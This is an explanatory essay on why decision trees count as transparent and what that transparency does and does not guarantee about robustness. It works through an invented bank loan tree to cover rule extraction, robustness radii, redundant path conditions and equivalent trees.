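# Why decision trees are considered transparent, and what that does and does not guarantee about robustness

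## What a decision tree is, and what transparency and robustness mean

A decision tree is a classifier, a procedure that sorts cases into classes such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. It applies a series of simple tests, each on one feature of the case. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, name health care and finance as fields where trees, and models that combine many trees, remain a prominent choice. Trees are valued largely because people can read them. Leo Breiman, a statistician who helped invent a standard method for learning trees, wrote in 2001 that "On interpretability, trees rate an A+". *Harnessing the Power of Choices in Decision Tree Learning* (2023) quotes him when it calls trees the most canonical example of an interpretable model.

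Every case starts at the root, which holds the first test. A test on a numerical feature compares it with a threshold, as in "income at least 40", and the answer determines which branch the case follows. A branch leads either to another test or to a leaf, which gives the decision. A path is the sequence of tests and answers from the root to one leaf. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, require that every possible case fit exactly one path and that every path fit at least one possible case. They point to published trees that break this requirement, some with paths that no case could follow and some with cases that fit no path.

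### The loan example

An imaginary bank records three things about each applicant: income in thousands a year, debt ratio (here, what the applicant owes as a percentage of their credit limits) and years in the current job. It decides with this tree:

- Income at least 40?
  - Yes: debt ratio below 35?
    - Yes: **approve**
    - No: **refuse**
  - No: debt ratio 20 or more?
    - Yes: **refuse**
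    - No: at least 5 years in the job?
      - Yes: **approve**
      - No: **refuse**

The tree has four tests and five leaves. The bank approves an applicant with an income of 45, a debt ratio of 30 and two years in the job, because the income is at least 40 and the debt ratio is below 35. This path does not test years in the job. If the income were 30 and everything else the same, the bank would refuse, because a debt ratio of 30 is too high on that side of the tree.

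Banks usually use an algorithm to learn such trees from past cases with known outcomes instead of writing them by hand. The standard algorithms are greedy, meaning they choose each test without considering how it will affect the rest of the tree. They start with all the past loans at the root, try the possible tests and keep the one that best separates good loans from bad. They repeat this within each resulting group until a group is nearly all of one class or the tree reaches a size limit. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) names CART (1984) and ID3 (1986), with its successor C4.5 (1993), as the most popular of these algorithms. According to *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), CART scores tests with the Gini index, ID3 with the information gain and C4.5 with the gain ratio. The Gini index of a group is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares,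 so it is 0 for a group of one class and 0.5 for an even mix of two. If 60 of 100 past loans were good, the index is 0.48. If "income at least 40" divides them into 50 loans with 45 good and 50 loans with 15 good, the two groups have indices of 0.18 and 0.42, or 0.30 on average, a reduction of 0.18. The test with the largest reduction goes at the root. Choosing tests greedily makes learning fast but, as *Experiments with Optimal Model Trees* (2025) points out, can make the tree more complex than it needs to be.

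### Transparency

A model is transparent if a person can inspect it and follow how it reaches a decision. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) associates transparency with the question of how a model works. He contrasts it with post-hoc explanation, which extracts further information from a trained model, often without showing how the model works.

By contrast, if the bank replaced its tree with a neural network with thousands of numerical weights, nobody could follow the network's arithmetic. The bank might then build a second, simpler model that imitates the network and show applicants that instead. Even if the second model were the loan tree, applicants who read it would learn how the imitation works, rather than how the network decides. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such an explanation must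 be wrong somewhere, since an imitation that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary. If the imitation agrees with the network on 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the network for the other 10%.

An imitation can make the same decisions as the original model but use different rules. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data she has worked with. An imitation could reproduce its predictions fairly well with a rule about race, and a judge who read that rule would wrongly believe that the original model uses race. Post-hoc methods work on any model, and their explanations can be useful. But when a decision tree makes the decisions itself, there is no second model whose rules could differ from the ones used.

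A model can be transparent in this sense without being published. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. If the bank kept the loan tree secret, applicants could not inspect it, but it would still be transparent to anyone with access.

Size matters too. Lipton distinguishes three levels at which a model can be transparent:

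- *Simulatability*: a person can take the input and the whole model and work through every step in reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each part, such as a single test, has a meaning that a person can grasp.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand how the learning algorithm behaves.

The loan tree is simulatable and decomposable. A tree with ten thousand leaves may have equally clear tests, and paths short enough to follow one at a time, but nobody could hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton concludes that trees are not intrinsically interpretable and that a deep one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. That seems right, and researchers now largely take it into account. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses his three levels and limits the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable.

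Some simple ideas also become hard to understand when expressed as a tree. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of two classes on either side of the diagonal line y = x. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase, and the resulting large set of if-then rules is about as informative to a human as a neural network's weights.

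There is no agreed point at which a model stops being readable. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) complain that the usual test is still "we know it when we see it", and propose a formal criterion to replace it. They also point out that an explanation can describe a model completely and accurately even when the model's predictions are wrong. For example, swapping "approve" and "refuse" at every leaf of the loan tree would reverse its decisions without changing how transparent it is.

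### Robustness

Write x for an applicant's three values and f(x) for the decision. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, call a classifier robust at x with radius r if

f(x') = f(x) for every x' within distance r of x.

The word "every" makes this a strong requirement. If a bank tried a thousand slightly altered versions of an application and got the same decision each time, it would have evidence of robustness but not a guarantee.

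The definition needs a distance. The usual one in this literature is the largest-change distance, written ℓ∞, which is the biggest change made to any one feature:

‖x' − x‖∞ = the largest of |x'ᵢ − xᵢ| over all features i.

Under this distance, "within r" allows all the features to change at once, each by up to r. If the bank recorded income in dollars, a raise of $3,000 would count as a change of 3,000 and outweigh any possible change in debt ratio, which cannot exceed 100. Researchers therefore scale each feature first so that it runs from 0 to 1. In the loan example, suppose income runs from 0 to 100 thousand, debt ratio from 0 to 100 and years in the job from 0 to 50. If an applicant goes from (45, 30, 2) to (42, 34, 3), the scaled features change by 0.03, 0.04 and 0.02, and the distance is the largest of these, 0.04.

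The choice of ranges is a judgement, and it affects every number that follows. If the bank had let income run to 200, the same fall in income would count for half as much. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) uses a different distance, measuring robustness by the smallest number of features that must change to flip a decision. This works well for yes-or-no features but less well for incomes, because a fall from 41 to 39 and a fall from 90 to 10 each count as one changed feature.

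The robustness radius of a case is the distance to the nearest input that gets a different decision. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, call it the minimal adversarial perturbation and write it as

r* = min ‖δ‖∞ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

where δ is the change to the input. (An income of exactly 40 passes the root test and anything below it fails, so there is no single nearest failing income; the radius then runs to the threshold itself.) For a sense of scale, Moshkovitz and colleagues measured the radius on correctly classified test cases for ordinary trees. In 2021 they reported averages of 0.23 on a breast cancer data set, 0.08 on diabetes data and 0.00, to two decimals, on spam emails. On several data sets made up entirely of yes-or-no features the average was 0.50, but that comes from the coding: the features take only the values 0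 and 1, and the learning algorithm puts every threshold halfway between.

A large radius does not by itself make a classifier good. If a bank's classifier refused everyone, no change of input could flip its decision. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of case to distinguish stability, where the decision stays the same under every allowed change, from robustness, where the decision stays the same and is also correct. Robust accuracy measures robustness in this stricter sense, as the share of test cases that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size r. It cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, because "no change" counts as one of the perturbations, and it cannot rise as r grows.

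Published figures for robust accuracy need some care because papers use different names for it and occasionally define it differently. Moshkovitz and colleagues call it "astuteness". Gerlach and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy", which they define as the fraction of cases on which the decision does not change, without stating that the decision must also be correct. Taken literally, this definition would score the bank that refuses everyone at 100%.

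Any such figure also depends on r, and Gerlach and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, earlier work had picked r arbitrarily for each data set. They instead start from a random forest, which takes a vote among many trees, and look for the r at which its adversarial accuracy is 10% below its ordinary accuracy in relative terms. On census, credit and fraud data, that r seemed to shrink as the trees got deeper, so the predictions of deeper trees trained in the ordinary way may be easier to flip.

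The data can limit the robust accuracy of any model. If two past applicants were almost identical and only one repaid, no classifier can be right about both and also give near-identical applicants the same decision. Moshkovitz and colleagues had to remove 21% of the examples from a version of a FICO credit data set with only yes-or-no features to eliminate near-identical pairs with opposite labels.

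### What "robust" can refer to

So far we have considered small changes to an input while the tree stays fixed, which might come from a typing error, a rounded salary or a slightly different month's payslip. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe how trees are vulnerable to such changes. A small change in the feature at the root can send a case into a different subtree, and the two subtrees may have little in common.

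Robustness can also mean that small changes in the training data have little effect on the model. Suppose that in the learning example a test on debt ratio had achieved a reduction of 0.17, compared with 0.18 for income. A few different loans in the records could have put debt ratio at the root instead and changed everything beneath it. If the tree were retrained next year, an applicant with the same income, debts and job might then get a different decision. The robustness radius does not measure this, because it is defined for a fixed model f.

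Some people alter their inputs on purpose. The technical literature often treats this as a special case of input changes. Calzavara and colleagues, for example, model an attacker who can move a case anywhere within a fixed distance. That model suits an opponent who has to keep changes small better than it suits loan applicants. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve a debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. Someone who owes 3,000 on a limit of 5,000 has a debt ratio of 60. If the lender doubles the limit, the ratio falls to 30, and with an income of 45 the loan tree's output changes from refusal to approval. The scaled feature has changed by 0.3, far more than most people would call small, yet the borrower is no better able to repay. How far people can move their inputs depends on how hard each change is to make, which the largest-change distance doesn't measure.

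The definition of transparency requires only that a person can inspect the tree and follow its decisions, and it covers none of these three problems. Which of them, if any, can a person settle by reading the tree?

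## How a tree becomes a set of rules, and why that counts as transparency

You can rewrite a decision tree as a list of if-then rules, one for each leaf, that makes the same decisions. Each rule joins the conditions on the path from the root to a leaf with "and", then gives the decision at that leaf. Each condition, called a literal, is the test itself where the path takes the "yes" branch and its opposite where the path takes the "no" branch, so that "income at least 40" becomes "income below 40".

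The loan tree has five leaves, so it gives five rules:

1. If income is at least 40 and the debt ratio is below 35, approve.
2. If income is at least 40 and the debt ratio is 35 or more, refuse.
3. If income is below 40 and the debt ratio is 20 or more, refuse.
4. If income is below 40, the debt ratio is below 20 and the applicant has at least 5 years in the job, approve.
5. If income is below 40, the debt ratio is below 20 and the applicant has less than 5 years in the job, refuse.

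A rule fires when a case satisfies all its literals, and exactly one of these rules fires for any applicant. At each test the applicant's value fits either the "yes" branch or the "no" branch and never both, so the walk from the root cannot stall or split, and it ends at one leaf. The rules themselves show the same thing. Any two paths part at some test, and from there one rule contains a literal and the other contains its opposite. Rules 1 and 4 both end in approval, for instance, but nobody has an income that is both at least 40 and below 40. (This assumes that the bank has a value for every feature it needs. If an applicant leaves income blank, the root test has no answer, and the bank has to decide separately what to do.)

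Rules that do not come from a tree can lack this property. Suppose a loan officer wrote "if income is at least 40, approve" and "if the debt ratio is 35 or more, refuse". An applicant with an income of 45 and a debt ratio of 50 would meet both conditions, and the bank would need a way to settle the conflict, such as an order of priority or a vote. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) treats this as a reason to rank trees above other rule models for interpretability, because a tree's rules typically divide the space of inputs without gaps or overlaps, so no vote is needed.

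Each of those regions is a leaf box, whose sides are thresholds or the limits of a feature. The box for rule 4 runs from 0 to 40 in income, from 0 to 20 in debt ratio and from 5 to 50 in years. With the feature ranges given earlier, the five boxes fill 0.21, 0.39, 0.32, 0.072 and 0.008 of the space of possible inputs, and these fractions add up to 1. The shares of actual applicants in each box could be quite different.

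### The tree as a logical formula

Income can take any number of values, but the root test cares only whether it reaches 40. "Income at least 40" is therefore a proposition, true or false of each applicant, and once the bank knows which, the exact income makes no further difference at that test. Write A for "income at least 40", B for "debt ratio below 35", C for "debt ratio 20 or more" and D for "at least 5 years in the job". With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the tree becomes

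approve = (A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬C ∧ D).

Logicians call this disjunctive normal form: an "or" of several "and" clauses, here one for each leaf that approves. The leaves that refuse give a second formula,

refuse = (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ C) ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬D).

Because exactly one rule applies in each case, the second formula is true whenever the first is false. The bank could fully describe the tree's decisions by publishing the two approval rules and adding "otherwise refuse".

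Four propositions have 16 combinations of true and false. Four of these are impossible, because no debt ratio is both 35 or more and below 20. The other twelve cover every possible applicant, and two applicants with the same combination always get the same decision. Checking these twelve cases, of which the tree approves five and refuses seven, therefore checks the tree on every possible input. Testing an unreadable model on trial applications would not give the same assurance, however many were used.

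### Quinlan's production rules

Copying out the paths is only one way to get rules from a tree. Ross Quinlan, who created ID3 and C4.5, developed a more ambitious method for deriving "production rules", as if-then rules were called in the expert systems of the time. *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1987) describes the method, which uses the training cases to generalise each rule and assess its reliability, then refines the collection as a whole. Quinlan reported that the final rules were usually simpler than the tree and more accurate on new cases.

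The simplified rules are a new classifier, though. Suppose the method dropped "debt ratio below 20" from rule 4, leaving "if income is below 40 and the applicant has at least 5 years in the job, approve". An applicant with an income of 30, a debt ratio of 50 and six years in the job would satisfy both this rule and rule 3, which leads to refusal, so there is no longer a guarantee that exactly one rule fires. If the bank uses the simplified rules to make its decisions, they can be transparent. If it decides with the tree but shows applicants the simplified rules, Rudin's objection applies, because those rules only imitate the tree.

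### The argument for transparency

The case for calling a tree transparent rests on three premises:

1. The rule that fires is the computation that produced the decision, not an approximation of it.
2. A person can carry out that computation by hand.
3. The rules are finite in number, so a person can list the whole model and check it.

If these are true, the tree meets the definition of transparency. The conversion guarantees that the rule is the computation for a tree of any size, as long as the rules copy the paths exactly. Whether a person can do the work by hand, or check the whole list, depends on the reader and on how much there is to read.

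*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) attributes the readability of trees to their form, because a tree is a series of questions, each chosen in light of the previous answer, which resembles the way people think. Breiman, whom the paper quotes, did not make an argument of this kind, but he gave trees an A+ for interpretability and "a B on prediction". On Breiman's grades, a bank that wants a readable model should expect to lose some accuracy.

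Rudin disputes that, arguing that when the features are meaningful, simple models often predict about as well as black boxes, so for high-stakes decisions an institution should use a model that people can read instead of trying to explain one that they can't. Bertsimas and Digalakis later gave her some support, reporting that trees learned by optimising the whole tree, instead of one test at a time, are often competitive with the best black-box models, though Bertsimas helped develop the whole-tree methods. The dispute is over how much accuracy a readable model gives up, and both sides assume that people can read a tree.

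### Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage case

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate the value of this transparency with a hypothetical bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm is not given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and in a test with ten real applicants whom a panel of human judges considers equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

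Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, it reaches its decisions about applicants. With a decision tree, an auditor may be able to discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born in, or used to live in, mostly poor areas.

The word "may" is appropriate because the rules would not show that address correlates with race. They would show that the tree tests past addresses and which applicants are denied a loan as a result, but the auditor would need another source to learn who lives where. Even so, the tree's auditor would know which feature to investigate, which an auditor of the network might not.

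Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat resistance to manipulation as a separate requirement from transparency. Their example is a machine that scans airline luggage for bombs, which has to withstand people who deliberately search for flaws in it, such as a shape that stops the scanner from recognising a pistol packed with it. They also ask for algorithms that are predictable to the people they govern, and compare this with the way courts follow precedent. When they wrote, they found that machine-learning journals seldom considered manipulation. That has changed, as the work on robust trees by Chen, Moshkovitz, Calzavara and their colleagues shows. The distinction still holds, because the auditor in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage example can read every rule of the tree without knowing how easily an applicant could get around it.

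### How transparency changes with size

With five rules, following a decision and understanding the model are almost the same task. As the tree grows, understanding the model becomes much harder than following a decision. A tree in which every path has ten tests has 1,024 leaves. An applicant can check her own refusal with ten comparisons, which takes about a minute. Checking the whole model means reading 1,024 rules containing 10,240 literals in total. At a minute per rule, that takes about 17 hours, and the reader would still have to remember how the rules relate to one another.

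In Lipton's terms, the big tree is no longer simulatable, but it may still be decomposable if its features are meaningful to a reader. If score 7 is a weighted mixture of forty facts about an account, a reader can check the literal "score 7 at least 0.31" without understanding it. Lipton's third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning procedure, which the rules don't describe. Someone who knows exactly how CART calculates the Gini index may still be unable to tell from the rules why income, rather than debt ratio, is at the root of the loan tree.

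In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, Luke Muehlhauser compares the transparency of systems made of logical rules with that of Bayesian networks, which link variables by probabilities. He writes that a system with 200 rules might be more transparent than a network with 200 nodes, but that the comparison is much less clear with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. At that size, a person can at least query the network about a particular variable, which may not be possible with the rules.

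A program can search a tree with 100,000 leaves for every approval with an income below 40 and return an exact list. But this helps only with questions that someone thinks to ask. If the tree contains a strange rule about applicants with 31 years in the job and nobody searches for it, the rule can go unnoticed, just as it could in a neural network.

Muehlhauser also asks how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the interface people use to inspect it. The question is partly empirical, and researchers have run relevant experiments.

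### Experiments with people who read trees

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, gave business students the same kinds of problem in four formats: decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several features. The students, who had not used any of the formats before, classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They answered significantly more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with the other formats, and voted decision tables the easiest to use.

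A decision table for the loan tree looks like this:

| Applicant | Debt ratio below 20 | Debt ratio from 20 to below 35 | Debt ratio 35 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income at least 40 | approve | approve | refuse |
| Income below 40, at least 5 years in the job | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Income below 40, less than 5 years in the job | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The last column shows directly that nobody with a debt ratio of 35 or more gets a loan. The five rules imply the same thing, but a reader has to combine two of them to see it, because rule 2 includes an unnecessary condition on income.

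Other experiments produced different rankings of the formats. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes one in which trees were better than a table for following conditional logic, and another in which structured if-then-else text was better than either trees or tables for identifying specific conditions. The best format seems to depend on the task. Since all of these formats can express the same logic, part of what people call a tree's transparency must come from its layout.

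The most detailed study of trees themselves is by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*. They gave 69 people an online survey with 98 questions about trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals, birds and fish. Of these people, 52 completed the whole survey and the other 17 did only the classification questions. The main set of eleven trees had between 3 and 11 leaves. Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers:

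| Task | What participants had to do | Correct answers | Mean time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class that the tree gives to an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Explain | Find which features would have to change, stay the same or not matter for the animal to get a different class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about animals | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
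| Discover | Find the unusual property of some members of a class, such as birds that don't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

These results support the premise that people can follow a small tree by hand. Participants took longer to classify an animal when its leaf was deeper in the tree, but they did not make noticeably more mistakes. They had more trouble with the "explain" task, which is similar to asking what would have to be different for a bank to approve a loan it refused. Data-mining experts got 96% of those answers right and students 83%. On the "discover" task, which requires scanning most of the tree, experts got 89% right and students only 64%, even though the trees had at most eleven leaves and the students could follow individual paths almost perfectly.

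Ordinary borrowers would probably do worse than these students, who all studied informatics and had taken at least an introductory data mining course. The study is also weak evidence about how people handle thresholds such as "debt ratio below 35", because fifteen of the sixteen features describing the animals are yes-or-no and only the number of legs is numerical. Piltaver and colleagues recommend confirming the results in more numerical domains, such as bank loans.

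The average difficulty rating of the eleven trees was strongly correlated with the number of leaves (0.97), and over 90% of participants found a tree with 4 leaves easier to understand than one with 10. Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to large trees, which they did not test, partly because the text would have been too small to read.

They also found that presentation had large effects. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants preferred a coloured diagram to a plain-text version of the same tree by an average of 2.3 points, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.5. These ratings are opinions about comprehensibility, not measurements of accuracy, but participants also took longer and made more mistakes when they had to verify a statement containing "not", and this effect was larger than that of adding leaves or depth. This matters when converting a tree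 into rules, because every "no" branch produces a negation. With a numerical feature, one can at least write "income below 40" instead of "not: income at least 40".

Researchers still use the classification task. *ReShap* (2026) showed 50 participants situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, along with a decision tree that plays it, and asked them to infer which action the tree would choose. The study measured their accuracy, their response time and, after four trials, their trust in the tree. This tests whether people can follow single decisions. With one tree and four trials, the study cannot show how well people understand a whole model, or how large a tree can get before they no longer understand it, and the argument for transparency most needs evidence on those two points.

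### What a rule leaves out

Suppose a reader does understand a rule completely. There are still things about the decision that the rule does not contain.

The rules don't explain why a threshold lies where it does. If the bank's past borrowers include someone with an income of 38 and someone with an income of 42, but nobody in between, any threshold above 38 and up to 42 divides them in the same way and gets the same Gini score. Standard learning algorithms choose the midpoint, so the rule contains the number 40. Of two new applicants with debt ratios of 30, the bank would then approve one with an income of 41 and refuse one with an income of 39, although it has no record of how anybody in that range repaid. A reader who sees "income at least 40" could easily mistake it for a considered policy.

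A rule also doesn't show whether a feature is a cause. The learning algorithm selects features that separate good loans from bad, and a feature can do that by correlation alone. For example, people who stay in a job for five years may repay more often because they are careful, or because their employers are stable. If so, an applicant who puts off changing jobs just to reach five years would satisfy the rule without becoming a safer borrower. The standard example of this problem is a rule learned from hospital records that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

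Finally, a rule leaves out how close a case is to a different decision. Incomes of 41 and 90 both satisfy "income at least 40", so the rule treats them the same. A reader who has the applicant's actual values can compare them with the thresholds, but being close to a threshold does not always mean being close to a different decision. Suppose two applicants have incomes of 41, one with a debt ratio of 10 and six years in the job, the other with a debt ratio of 30 and two years. The bank approves both under rule 1 and could give both the same explanation. If their incomes fell to 39, the first would still get the loan under rule 4, but the second would be refused under rule 3. Rule 1 alone does not show this difference, so a reader has to check the rules that apply on the other side of the threshold.

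## Paths that contain unnecessary conditions

A rule copied from a path can include conditions that make no difference to the decision. For example, rule 2 of the loan tree requires an income of at least 40, although the bank refuses everyone with a debt ratio of 35 or more. An applicant earning 45 who received rule 2 as an explanation might well wonder whether their income counted against them.

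A set of literals is a *sufficient reason* for a decision if every possible input that satisfies all of them gets that decision. It is a *minimal sufficient reason* if removing any one literal would make it no longer sufficient. Research papers also call a minimal sufficient reason an abductive explanation or a PI-explanation, after "prime implicant", the term in logic. Every path is a sufficient reason for the decision at its leaf, and a path is *redundant* if it is not a minimal one.

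### Finding the spare conditions

An algorithm can shorten a rule by starting with all the literals on its path and testing them one at a time. It drops a literal and checks whether any input could satisfy the remaining literals and still reach a leaf with a different decision. If so, it puts the literal back; otherwise, the literal stays out. One pass is enough, because dropping other literals later only lets in more inputs, so a literal that was put back stays necessary.

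Rule 4 approves applicants with an income below 40, a debt ratio below 20 and at least 5 years in the job. The income literal can go, because no applicant who satisfies the other two can be refused. Of the rules that refuse applicants, rule 2 applies only to debt ratios of 35 or more, rule 3 only to debt ratios of 20 or more, and rule 5 only to people with less than 5 years in the job. The other two literals have to stay. If the debt literal were also dropped, rule 4 would cover someone with six years in the job, an income of 45 and a debt ratio of 50, whom the tree refuses. If the literal on years were dropped instead, rule 4 would cover someone with an income of 30, a debt ratio of 10 and two years in the job, whom the tree also refuses.

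For the whole tree, the procedure gives:

| Rule | Decision | Minimal sufficient reason | Spare literal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | income at least 40, debt ratio below 35 | none |
| 2 | refuse | debt ratio 35 or more | income at least 40 |
| 3 | refuse | income below 40, debt ratio 20 or more | none |
| 4 | approve | debt ratio below 20, at least 5 years in the job | income below 40 |
| 5 | refuse | income below 40, less than 5 years in the job | debt ratio below 20 |

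Three of the five paths are redundant, and their leaf boxes fill 47% of the space of possible inputs.

For a path with k literals in a tree with n leaves, the procedure needs fewer than k × n checks, and each check only compares ranges of values. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) reports that finding one minimal reason took 1.7 seconds on a laptop for a tree with 1,203 nodes (tests and leaves together) and 401 features.

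A decision can have several minimal reasons, and the order in which you try the literals determines which one you find, so it may not be the shortest. Izza and colleagues note that finding the shortest is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every tree. There can also be too many minimal reasons to list. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev construct trees in which a decision holds as long as one particular feature and at least one feature from each of r pairs keep their values. Each minimal reason includes one feature from every pair, so there are at least 2^r minimal reasons. Their tree with 1,203 nodes has r = 200, so a single decision has more than 10^60 minimal reasons.

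### Why a better tree may not help

Izza and colleagues prove that even the smallest correct decision tree can have paths with unnecessary conditions, so such conditions are not always a sign of careless learning. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has at least one of ten warning flags. A tree that gets every case right has to test the flags one after another. An applicant whose only flag is the one tested last follows a path with ten literals, nine of which record that a flag is absent, although the one flag that is present is a sufficient reason for refusal. With m flags, the path has m literals and the minimal reason still has one, so there is no limit to how much longer than necessary a path can be.

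They also show which trees have no redundant paths. Each path has to be a minimal sufficient reason for its decision and, as in any tree, no two paths can overlap. This is a demanding combination, and the loan policy cannot meet it. Consider three applicants who all have a debt ratio of 10:

- Ana has an income of 45 and two years in her job.
- Ben has an income of 30 and six years in his.
- Cara has an income of 45 and six years in hers.

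The bank approves all three. Ana qualifies through her income and debt ratio, so a path without unnecessary conditions would not test her years in the job, and Cara would follow the same path. Ben qualifies through his debt ratio and years in the job, so his path would not test income, and Cara would follow that path too. Since Cara can follow only one path, Ana and Ben would have to share it. That path would test neither income nor years in the job, so the tree would also approve someone with an income of 30, a debt ratio of 10 and two years in the job, whom the bank refuses. Every tree that makes this bank's decisions therefore contains at least one path with an unnecessary condition.

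### How common redundant paths are

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees without redundancy are extremely unlikely in practice. In 2022 they tested this on 67 public data sets with two learning tools. One was Interpretable AI, a package aimed at interpretable trees, whose trees they limited to six tests per path. The other was ITI (Incremental Tree Induction), whose trees were deeper on average.

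| | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant paths, on average | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Share of possible inputs on those paths, on average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Largest such share for any data set | 89% | 98% |
| Average time to remove the redundancy from a tree | 0.06 seconds | 0.29 seconds |

On the redundant paths, an average of 16% to 65% of the features were unnecessary, depending on the data set. Calling a tree with no redundant paths "extremely unlikely" is still slightly too strong. Three of the 30 data sets with detailed results in the paper gave Interpretable AI trees with no redundant paths, and one of those trees had 61 paths.

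Trees designed to be as small as possible have the same problem. One published tree, produced by a method for learning optimal sparse trees, classifies tic-tac-toe boards by whether five particular squares contain an X. One of its paths tests all five squares. But if the top-right and bottom-right squares both contain an X, the tree gives the same answer whatever the other three contain, so those two tests are enough. Six of the tree's eight paths contain unnecessary conditions. Izza and colleagues also list 24 example trees from textbooks and surveys, including the first figure in the book that introduced CART, and every one has at least one such path. They don't claim that the list is representative, but it suggests that many people have published such trees without noticing. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives an earlier example from a tiny tree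 that predicts whether people will play tennis. For a humid, overcast day, the path tests both humidity and outlook, although an overcast sky alone determines the prediction.

The gap can be much larger in deep trees. In one tree learned from thyroid data, a path of length 40 reduces to reasons with five or six features. Some of that reduction may come from repeated tests of the same feature, which are common in ITI's trees.

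### Different trees, same decisions

The paths also depend on which tree the bank happens to use. It could replace its tree with this one:

- Debt ratio 35 or more?
  - Yes: **refuse**
  - No: income at least 40?
    - Yes: **approve**
    - No: debt ratio 20 or more?
      - Yes: **refuse**
      - No: at least 5 years in the job?
        - Yes: **approve**
        - No: **refuse**

This tree has four tests and five leaves, like the original, and makes the same decision about every possible applicant, but the explanations differ. The original tree refuses an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt ratio of 50 because the income is below 40 and the debt ratio is 20 or more. The new tree refuses the same applicant because the debt ratio is 35 or more, and does not test income.

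*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such duplicates are. For each of four data sets, the researchers collected every tree with at most three tests per path whose combined score for errors and size was within 0.02 of the best possible. They then removed trivially redundant trees, where the last test on some path leads to the same decision either way, and counted how many different sets of decisions remained. The numbers are averages over five versions of each data set.

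| Data set | Near-optimal trees | Without trivial duplicates | Different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon acceptance | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

Most of the duplication was trivial. Even without it, there were roughly two trees for each distinct set of decisions.

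Equivalent trees can make different features look important. In an example from McTavish and colleagues, a case has to meet two yes-or-no conditions. One feature scores twice as high as the other on a common measure of importance, which adds up each feature's reductions in the Gini index. In an equivalent tree that tests the features in the opposite order, the scores are reversed. Income's position at the root of the loan tree can mislead in a similar way, because for 83% of the space of possible inputs the decision would be the same at any income.

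Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that equivalent trees have exactly the same sufficient reasons, so the minimal reasons do not depend on which of those trees is used. They also give a fast test for equivalence, which compares each leaf of one tree with every leaf of the other that gives a different decision and checks whether any input could reach both. The two loan trees have twelve such pairs, and no input can reach both leaves in any pair, so the trees are equivalent.

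The new tree also shows a limitation of the 2022 measurements. Its path for incomes below 40 and debt ratios from 20 to below 35 contains two literals about debt, "below 35" and "20 or more". "Below 35" is unnecessary, because the bank also refuses people with low incomes and higher debt ratios. But the procedure that Izza and colleagues used can only drop whole features. It cannot drop debt ratio, so it keeps both literals and does not count the path as redundant. Their figures may therefore understate the number of unnecessary conditions in trees that test a numerical feature more than once.

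### What shortening the rules changes

McTavish and colleagues propose replacing a tree's rules with a simplified "or" of "and" clauses that has no spare literals. For the bank this would be:

approve = (income at least 40 and debt ratio below 35) or (debt ratio below 20 and at least 5 years in the job).

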